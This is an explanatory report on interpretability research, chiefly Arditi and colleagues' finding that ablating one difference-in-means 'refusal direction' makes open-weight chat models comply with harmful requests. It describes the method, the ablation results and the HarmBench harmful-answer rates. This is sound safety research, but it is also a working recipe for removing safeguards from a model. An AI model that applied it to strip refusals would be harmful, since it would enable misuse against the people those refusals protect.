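# When One Internal Direction Controls a Language Model's Behavior

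## Directions inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. Training sets its parameters, the fixed numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reported 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger of two models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that setting one computed number to zero wherever it appeared largely stopped 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. This is surprising because a behavior as general as refusal might be spread too widely over the parameters for anyone to isolate.

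That number is not a parameter. The model computes it afresh for every input, and it takes some geometry to say where it is.

Researchers have looked for internal directions that control refusal, sycophancy, and truthfulness. A model refuses when it declines a request, such as one for instructions on breaking into a neighbor's house. It is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy, for example by praising a weak business plan as excellent because the user said she was proud of it. It is truthful when its answers match the facts, especially on questions where a popular misconception offers an easy wrong answer, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Refusal is the easiest of the three to recognize from the text alone, because refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Judging whether praise is sycophantic requires some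 idea of what the model would have told a user with no stake in the plan.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change), has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list they started from. If x_l is one token's list at the start of layer l, then

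x_(l+1) = x_l + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and starts again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original list plus everything the earlier layers have added. It may hold hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Its values on a particular input are called activations. A 20-token question passing through 32 layers produces 640 lists of activations, one for each token after each layer.

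Each layer only adds to the stream, so whatever it adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this also means that one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust the parameters to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect any single number in the list, such as the 17th, to stand for anything. If the stream holds a concept in some simple form, the place to look is in combinations of numbers.

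The DeepSeek-V4 models carry several parallel residual streams instead of the usual one, and each layer starts from a weighted mix of them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that a typical attention or MLP block in the smaller model, which has four streams, effectively uses about two. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several. A direction in such a model could lie in any one of the streams or in the mix that a layer receives, so a claim about it has to specify which. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied all have a single stream.

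### Directions and coordinates

One can picture a list of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Call it r. The coordinate of an activation x along r is the dot product

r·x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_d x_d

which is a single number measuring how far x reaches along r. This is the sort of number that Arditi and colleagues set to zero. It draws on every entry of the list, so changing it generally means changing thousands of entries by small amounts, in fixed proportions.

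The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers choose two contrasting sets of inputs, say harmful requests and harmless ones, run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer and one token position. They average the activations within each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

r = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two averages and the bars stand for length. The result is the difference-in-means direction.

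Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation x = (2, 1) has coordinate 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along r. That is closer to the harmless average's coordinate of 1.4 than to the harmful average's 6.4, so on this measure the new request looks harmless.

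The formula does not guarantee that r represents harm. If the harmful requests in the sample were also longer or ruder than the others, the difference would reflect length or rudeness as well, so r isolates harm only to the extent that the two sets differ in nothing else.

### Changing a coordinate

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behavior. One form of it, activation addition, adds a multiple of the direction:

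x' = x + αr

With α = 3, the example becomes (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and its coordinate rises from 2 to 5. The coordinate always changes by α because r has length one.

Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

In the example this means subtracting 2r, which gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new coordinate along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Neither operation changes the part of x at right angles to r. Subtracting 5r from (3.8, 3.4), for instance, also gives (0.8, −0.6). In a real model that part has thousands of dimensions, which is a reason to hope that an edit along one direction will leave the model's other abilities alone, though later layers process the edited activation and may produce unexpected results.

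Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by the amount needed to bring its coordinate to zero. After ablation, the coordinate contains no information about the input. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value. In the example, the typical harmless request has a coordinate of 1.4, so ablation pushes even harmless requests below their normal value.

Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer, at every token position. This was enough to make Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. To ablate the direction, they intervened at every layer and token position, because otherwise a later layer could write the component back.

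How large α should be depends on the model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Among texts of the same class, the average per-dimension variance of the activations was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A push that would overwhelm LLaMA might have little effect on Gemma, so they set the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. They also compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. Without such a control, one direction can look better than another merely because the experimenter pushed harder.

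### Reading a concept and changing a behavior

A direction can also serve as a detector. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit to activations from labeled texts, such as true and false statements. It computes a weighted sum w·x, where w is the direction and x is the activation, and compares it with a threshold. The probe does not change how the model runs.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature often conflates the two. They distinguish the formation of a representation (the input produces a readable pattern) from its use (the pattern affects the output). Probes provide evidence about formation, but only an intervention can establish use. A variable may be perfectly readable and still have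 no causal connection to what the model writes, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) also stresses.

A direction that detects a property well can be poor for steering. In the two-number stream, where the averages differ by (3, 4), suppose that within each set the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 16, and the two are uncorrelated. Fisher's discriminant, the classical method for separating two such groups, multiplies the difference in averages by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Here that means dividing each entry by its variance, which gives (3, 0.25). The resulting probe gives the second number very little weight, which is sensible for detection because that number is noisy. But steering with this direction barely changes the second number, where the two sets' averages differ most.

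Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering a model. They built a family of directions ranging from a version of Fisher's discriminant to the plain difference in means, and tested each one both as a probe and for steering. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction. The best steering directions were closer to the difference in means. The best probes gave a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. But on truthfulness, the best probes shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at the same level of side effects. On sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference in means.

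*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions along which a change has a large effect later in the model. This improved steering substantially but lowered the probes' median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. Some of what an ordinary probe detects therefore lies along directions that have very little effect. High probe accuracy is weak evidence that a direction controls anything, and a direction that makes a mediocre probe can still work well for steering.

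### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction owes much to early work on word representations, which represented each word as a list of numbers. The difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothesis as a claim about both control and reading. Adding or subtracting a concept's direction changes the model's behavior accordingly, and the coordinate along that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present.

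The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form, a distinction that comes from Smith (2024), in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. He wrote the essay while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind. On the weak form, some or many of the concepts a network uses are directions. On the strong form all of them are, or the vast majority. An activation would then be little more than a weighted sum of concept directions,

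x ≈ α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + α₃r₃ + …

and a long enough catalog of directions would go most of the way to describing what the model represents. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form good and the strong form speculative. Looking back later, he wrote that he should have been more confident. His target was the strong form together with the assumption that each direction has one humanly understandable meaning, and he now thinks that combination is wrong. There are known exceptions to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, advises safety researchers not to build on linearity at all.

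The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. It claims only that some concepts are directions, so finding a concept that is not a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. Their survey includes an example of why the exact concept matters. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

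Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest probes and the strongest steering in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. Researchers therefore have to establish a direction for refusal by experiment, in a particular model and at a particular layer, and finding one would not show whether sycophancy or truthfulness has one too.

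A direction that steers refusal may not be the model's whole representation of refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may also have a causal role in refusal, and that these may not be directions.

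## What it means for one direction to mediate a behavior

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper makes a causal claim, that a single direction mediates refusal. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. For example, quitting smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, perhaps partly by lowering blood pressure. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland gave a mathematical form to the question of what fraction of such a benefit comes by other routes, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts.

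Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or merely because the request mentions a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. Models that refuse for these different reasons might behave alike on a narrow set of test prompts, but one that detects toxicity itself is much more likely to behave safely on unfamiliar requests.

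Here, the cause X is the type of request, harmful or harmless, and the outcome Y is whether the model refuses. The proposed mediator M is the coordinate along a direction r. The request may also affect the outcome through routes that bypass this coordinate, such as other directions, token positions and layers.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Most later work uses the definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of his examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's direct effect, one would give each patient the drug but keep their aspirin dose at what they would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

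Write X = 0 for a harmless request and X = 1 for a harmful one. M(x) is the value that the mediator takes by itself when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when X = x and the experimenter forces the mediator to the value m. Averaging over inputs, the effects are

total effect: TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

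total indirect effect: TIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The total indirect effect equals TE − NDE. Like the natural indirect effect, it measures what happens when the mediator changes from its harmless value to its harmful one, but with a harmful request instead of a harmless one.

Natural effects use the value of the mediator that each individual would have had. Pearl contrasts them with controlled effects, where the experimenter fixes the mediator at one value for everybody, such as the same dose of aspirin for all patients. The difference matters when researchers set a coordinate to zero on every input.

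Names for these effects vary between papers. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025) notes that the natural indirect effect defined above is also called the pure indirect effect. *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) uses "natural indirect effect" for what this report calls the total indirect effect. A claim that a variable mediates 80% of an effect is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

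### From patients to language models

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. According to Pearl (2014), *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Robins and Greenland noted that even randomizing both the treatment and the mediator does not generally solve this, and researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years. Language models don't have this problem, because researchers can run the same model on the same prompt any number of times and change one thing each time.

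Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias, mostly in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" was 3.1% and of "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 93 here.

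They then treated parts of the model as mediators. These were neurons, by which they meant single entries in a list of activations, and attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention part. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set that neuron to the value it had in the sentence about the man. On a related task that used attention heads, intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal methods for interpreting language models, and they list directions among the mediators that researchers now study. Researchers can read a neuron's value directly from the activations, but they first have to find a direction that mixes many neurons.

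The operation now usually goes by the name of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as follows. Run the model on a source prompt and save its activations, then run it on a destination prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. To patch only the coordinate along r, one shifts the destination's activation x until its coordinate matches that of the source's activation s:

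x' = x + (r·s − r·x) r

In the two-number stream from before, the request at (2, 1) has a coordinate of 2 along r. Raising that coordinate to the harmful average of 6.4 means adding 4.4r, which gives (4.64, 4.52). Setting the coordinate to a target in this way is activation addition with an α that varies by input, and directional ablation is the special case where the target is zero.

Patching the harmful coordinate into harmless requests gives Y(0, M(1)), and patching the harmless coordinate into harmful requests gives Y(1, M(0)). These two quantities and the unpatched model's refusal rates are enough to compute the four formulas. Both patches create a mixed state that the model may never reach on a real input, which is one reason patching results can mislead.

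The choice of prompt pairs also matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Any share measured this way is therefore specific to the prompts used. With Heimersheim and Nanda's prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt identifies those that process the language. For refusal, one might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbor's house with a request for help painting it. A question about the weather would be a worse match because it would mix the effect of harm with that of the topic.

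### A worked example

Suppose that a model's refusal rates are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Coordinate from a harmless request | Coordinate from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 2% | 60% |
| Harmful request | 10% | 98% |

The unpatched model refuses 2% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones, so the total effect is 96 percentage points. Giving harmless requests the harmful coordinate raises refusal from 2% to 60%, so the natural indirect effect is 58 points, or 60% of the total effect. Giving harmful requests the harmless coordinate lowers refusal from 98% to 10%, so the total indirect effect is 88 points, or 92% of the total effect. The natural direct effect is 8 points, the difference between 10% and 2%.

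So both 60% and 92% are correct answers to how much of the effect this direction mediates. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, interprets NIE/TE as the extent to which mediation was sufficient for the response, and 1 − NDE/TE as the extent to which it was necessary. In the example, 60% of the effect would remain if harmful requests changed only the coordinate, and 92% would disappear if they changed everything except the coordinate.

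The two shares differ because the coordinate interacts with the rest of the model's state. Changing the coordinate shifts the refusal rate by 58 points when the rest of the state comes from a harmless request and by 88 points when it comes from a harmful one. The extra 30 points appear only when the coordinate and the rest of the state both change, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide them between the two. The total indirect effect counts them as mediated, while the natural indirect effect leaves them out. Without any interaction, the shift would be 88 points in both cases, the model would refuse 90% of harmless requests given the harmful coordinate, and both shares would be 92%.

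Thresholds are a natural source of interaction. Pearl analyzed a model in which a person responds only if the combined push from a direct path and a mediated path exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is high, exceeding it usually takes both paths, so the necessary share is larger than the sufficient share. The sufficient share is larger when the threshold is low, because either path is often enough by itself. With the coefficients he chose, a standard regression would have given a mediated share of one third regardless of the threshold.

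Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme cases as logic gates. If the model refuses only when the coordinate and some other signal both indicate harm (an AND gate), patching the coordinate into a harmless request does nothing, while removing it from a harmful request stops the refusal. The natural indirect effect is then zero, and the total indirect effect is 100% of the total effect. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), the results are reversed. They add that a model may have backup components that become active only when researchers disrupt the main ones, so removing a main component can have a deceptively small effect.

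The gap between the two shares can be large even without a perfect gate. Pearl constructed a hypothetical trial in which a drug raises the cure rate by 46 percentage points and also stimulates an enzyme. Stimulating the enzyme without giving the drug would produce less than 8% of this benefit, but 30% of the benefit would be lost if the drug could not stimulate the enzyme. Pearl concludes that the enzyme acts more as a catalyst for the drug than as a cure by itself.

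Only experiments can show whether there is much interaction in a given model. Vig and colleagues found that for attention heads, the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total effect, which surprised them because the system is so nonlinear. But they studied pronouns in GPT-2, so we can't infer from their result how refusal works in a chat model.

The scale of the outcome also matters. Measuring refusal in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of refusing) instead of percentage points changes the shares in the invented example from 60% and 92% to 55% and 78%. Both scales are valid, but percentage points describe how many requests the model refuses, while log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%.

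### Full mediation and four weaker claims

Full mediation means that the type of request affects refusal only through the coordinate. In the example, the model would refuse harmful requests with a harmless coordinate 2% of the time, the same rate as for harmless requests, and would refuse harmless requests with a harmful coordinate 98% of the time, the same rate as for harmful requests. Both shares would then be 100%.

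A direct effect of zero is not enough to show that a cause works only through a mediator. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a drug, and the drug works for him only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured at the amount of aspirin he would take without the drug, which is none. If aspirin alone also does nothing for him, it would be odd to say that the drug cures him only by making him take aspirin.

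Averages can also hide a failure of full mediation, which has to hold for individual requests. Patching might make the model refuse some requests more often and others less often, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Shares of the total effect are also hard to interpret when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl mentions a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Preventing pregnancy would offset some of the pill's direct harm, so the direct effect could be more than 100% of the total.

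Experiments on steering usually test something weaker than full mediation. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

- Necessity: ablating the direction suppresses the behavior.
- Sufficiency: adding the direction induces it.
- Specificity: little else changes when one does either.
- Uniqueness: no other direction has the same effect.

A direction can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency without mediating any of the effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever c + h is at least 8, where c is the coordinate along r at the last token of the request and h is a signal that later layers collect from the earlier tokens. Harmless requests have c = 5 and h = 0, so c + h = 5 and the model complies. Harmful requests have c = 6 and h = 5, so c + h = 11 and it refuses.

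Ablating r sets c to zero, which lowers the sum for harmful requests to 5, and the model stops refusing them. Adding 5r to harmless requests raises their sum to 10, and the model starts refusing them. Both experiments succeed by the usual standards. But giving harmless requests the value of c from harmful requests raises their sum only to 6, and the reverse patch lowers the sum for harmful requests only to 10. Neither patch changes any decision, so the natural indirect effect and the total indirect effect are both zero, because the difference in h alone accounts for the model refusing harmful requests and not harmless ones.

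The edits succeeded because they were much larger than 1, the natural difference between the two kinds of request. Adding r with α = 1 would have failed. So a steering experiment is better evidence of mediation when it changes the coordinate only as much as real requests do.

Using a difference-in-means direction does not rule this out. The direction captures the whole difference between the two averages at the layer and token position where researchers compute it, since the averages are equal along every perpendicular direction. But it may miss differences at other positions and layers, as with h, and differences that do not show up in an average.

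A direction that mediates refusal may also affect other behavior, so its specificity needs a separate test. Scrambling all of a model's activations would suppress refusal too, because the model would no longer write intelligible sentences. Even a narrower ablation can remove more than the experimenter intended. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations on the Colosseum prompt contain information about the language, the landmark and the kind of sentence, and that ablation disrupts whichever of these the ablated component is relevant to. A test of specificity would compare the edited and unedited models on ordinary tasks. A direction that fully mediates refusal could still fail this test if, for example, later layers also used its coordinate to set the tone of the reply.

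A direction can fully mediate a behavior without being the only one that does. If a coordinate in layer 10 determines another in layer 20, and the second determines refusal, each can mediate 100% of the effect. The shares for different mediators therefore need not add up to 100%.

Overlap between directions makes uniqueness even harder to test. Suppose a direction q has a dot product of 0.8 with r. Adding αq to an activation raises its coordinate along r by 0.8α. Adding 1.25αq therefore changes that coordinate as much as adding αr, although it also moves the activation perpendicular to r. If q induces refusal, this may be only because q partly points along r. Testing whether refusal has separate directions requires experiments that control for this overlap.

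### Two traps in ablation

Ablation resembles a test of necessity, but it does not generally measure the total indirect effect. Measuring that effect requires setting the coordinate to the value it would have had on a harmless request, while ablation sets it to zero. Pearl makes a similar point with his drug example. Preventing the headaches the drug causes is different from preventing all headaches, since patients also get headaches for other reasons.

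Using ablation instead of patching to estimate the mediated share can make it too high or too low. Suppose that harmless requests in the invented example have an average coordinate of 1.4, as in the two-number stream. Patching harmful requests down to a harmless value leaves 10% refusals, but ablation lowers the coordinate to zero and might leave only 1%. Refusal would then fall by 97 points, more than the total effect of 96, giving an apparent share of 101%. If the harmless average is −3 instead, ablation still lowers the coordinate only to zero, and perhaps half of harmful requests are still refused. A direction that mediates 92% of the effect would then appear to mediate 50%.

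Common usage hides this difference. Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect as the change in the output when the mediator is set to another value, which may come from another input, an average over many inputs, or a constant, typically zero. Only a value from the matching input gives Pearl's quantity. Heimersheim and Nanda call replacement with an average slightly more principled than replacement with zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. For the same reason, zero may put the model in a state unlike any it reached in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. When such an ablation stops a model from refusing, the model may have lost the signal that distinguishes harmful requests, or the edit may have put it in a state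 that its later layers handle badly.

It is also a mistake to treat ablation at every layer as an intervention on one variable. With the 20-token question and 32 layers mentioned earlier, the ablation sets 640 coordinates to zero. These coordinates share a direction, but a model could use that direction for one purpose in layer 3 and another in layer 20.

Vig and colleagues found that changing neurons together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In the small version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The joint result equals the total effect by definition, because the word they changed could influence the output only through those neurons. For attention heads the discrepancy was at most 11.3%, so its size depends on which parts of the model one changes. Ablating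 one direction everywhere is a far smaller intervention than changing every neuron, but it is still a joint one, and its effect may greatly exceed what any one of the 640 coordinates could produce. Abécassis and colleagues point out more generally that the joint effect of several mediators does not represent the contribution of any particular one.

Intervening at a single layer also has a drawback, because later layers may restore the coordinate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that patching the harmless coordinate into harmful requests lowers refusal from 98% to 70% when done only at layer 14, and to 10% when done at every layer. The total indirect effect is then 28 points (29% of the total effect) for the layer 14 coordinate and 88 points (92%) for the set of coordinates at all layers. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mediators. Refusals that return through the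 coordinate at layer 20 count toward the direct effect if the mediator is the layer 14 coordinate, and toward the indirect effect if it is the set. The claim that one direction mediates 92% of refusal would be true of the set, but it would not mean that a single number at one layer determines whether the model refuses.

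## The refusal direction experiment

Arditi and colleagues presented their result at NeurIPS 2024. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), 01.AI's Yi (6 and 34 billion), Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion), and Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The developers had all trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but their methods differed. Alibaba and 01.AI used examples of good answers, while Google and Meta also used preferences between answers. A result that holds in all 13 models is therefore unlikely to come from one company's training method.

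For each of 13 models, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public collections for testing safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each model needed its own direction because a direction in one model's residual stream has no meaning in another's. The researchers then tested each direction on requests they had not used to compute it.

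Because the two sets come from different collections, the direction probably also reflects differences in wording and topic. This matters less for a causal test than for a detector. Removing a direction that partly reflects style may still stop a model from refusing, but removing one that reflects only style probably won't.

### Removing the direction

The first test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud, malware and invasion of privacy. Each model responded to each request twice, once normally and once with its refusal direction ablated at every layer and token position.

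Arditi and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, labels safe. Neither score is enough alone. A model that produces gibberish or refuses in unusual words will get a refusal score of zero. Gibberish would still get a high safety score because it isn't harmful.

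Ablation lowered both scores in all 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%. The drop in the safety score is more informative because it rules out the possibility that ablation merely stopped the model from writing the stock phrases. The classifier considered 85 of the 100 answers harmful. At least 14 of the other 15 answers contained no stock phrase and were still safe. They could be refusals worded differently, evasive replies or failed attempts to help.

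Ablation also reduces refusal in models outside the original 13. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that it lowered the refusal score on harmful requests from 98% to 0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 85% to 4% in Qwen-1.5-0.5B. The Qwen model is less than a third the size of the smallest of the original 13.

In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) repeated each intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a random direction to test whether any disturbance of the residual stream could have the same effect. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, while ablating the random direction left it at 100%. In a second run with a fresh sample of requests, the model refused 12% after the difference-in-means direction was ablated and 100% after the random one was.

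This control is limited because ablating a random direction barely disturbs the model. In a space with d dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√d of the activation's length, or less than 3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where d is 1,536. The component along the refusal direction may be much larger. A fairer control would remove an equally large component unrelated to refusal.

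Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, but the unmodified model refused only about 40% of harmful requests, below the 50% minimum he had set beforehand. A model has to refuse reliably before anyone can test whether it has a refusal direction, so he could not run a meaningful test.

The necessity claim, that ablating the direction suppresses refusal, therefore holds up well under these conditions. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the refusal behavior the direction mediates, because ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which isn't necessarily its value on a harmless request. Leung's unmodified model refused 16% of harmless requests. If ablation had simply made harmful requests look like harmless ones, we would expect the ablated model to refuse roughly 16% of the harmful requests too, but it refused none. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests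 differ in other ways, but it suggests that ablation made the model more compliant than it normally is on harmless requests.

### Adding the direction

The second test tried to induce refusal on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between the two averages at a single layer, without first scaling it to length one. This kind of intervention produced the yoga refusal described earlier.

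The size α was set from the data, as the average amount by which real harmful requests differ from real harmless ones. This makes the experiment a better test of mediation than it might have been with another size.

However, the researchers added the vector at every token position, whereas a harmful request can change the coordinate only once its harmful content appears. Suppose a request begins "Please explain how to" and then describes a burglary. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at "Please explain how to" are the same as they would be if the request went on to describe painting a fence. By adding the vector at those tokens too, the researchers gave the model a stronger signal than any real request would, even though the shift at each token was of a natural size. The result is close to a natural indirect effect but may overstate it.

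Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that the refusal rate rose from 2% to 75% for Gemma-2-9B and from 3% to 68% for Qwen-1.5-0.5B. In Leung's reproduction, the rate rose from 16% to 84%, while with a random vector of the same length it was 9%. The random vector is a fair control because both vectors move the activations the same distance.

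In these three models, adding the direction caused refusal less consistently than ablating it prevented refusal. Gemma-2-9B still answered a quarter of harmless requests after the direction was added, but it refused no harmful requests after the direction was ablated. One possible explanation is that the coordinate interacts with the rest of the model's state. Another is that ablation covers every layer and addition only one.

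Because of that difference in coverage, the two tests also concern different mediators, the coordinate at one layer and the set of coordinates at all layers. Both results could hold even if no single layer's coordinate were necessary, because the model might be able to build up the signal at several points, any one of which would be enough.

### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues used four standard benchmarks to check whether removing the direction affected anything besides refusal. MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. TruthfulQA asks questions that people may answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the direction was removed from the largest model of each family.

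| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, some scores rose and others fell, but the changes were small and consistent with noise. On TruthfulQA, all five models got worse. If the true effect were zero and the five results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. The researchers found the same pattern in the smaller models.

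They suggest that TruthfulQA scores fall because the benchmark has questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics on which chat models refuse. They also point out that other researchers saw scores on the same benchmark fall after using further training to undo a model's safety training. Those researchers had not removed any particular direction, so the drop may come with the loss of refusal, however it is caused.

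If that is right, the direction is no worse than other ways of removing refusal, but it is still not specific to refusal in the sense defined earlier. A model doesn't need to refuse anything to say correctly that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, so if it gives this answer less reliably after the edit, it has lost something besides the ability to decline a request. Perhaps safety training teaches a general reluctance to go along with dubious ideas, and the same coordinate carries both that reluctance and the decision to refuse. Or the direction may mix refusal with something else, and removing one that isolated refusal would not change TruthfulQA scores. The benchmark scores can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

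The benchmark loss of one to three and a half points is small next to the effect on refusal, which was 94 points in Llama-3 8B. A loss that size hardly matters to the model's usefulness, but it is a clue that the coordinate does more than its name implies. Benchmarks of this sort are also a narrow check. They mostly have short answers that a program can mark, so they would not detect a change in tone or a new readiness to agree with whatever the user says.

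### The effect of the system prompt

A separate comparison on HarmBench complicates the paper's title more than any other result, but it has received little attention. HarmBench is another collection of harmful requests, with its own classifier for deciding whether an answer does what the request asked. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from three Llama-2 models and three Qwen models and tested them on 159 of these requests. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The table shows how often the models produced harmful answers after the direction was removed.

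| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

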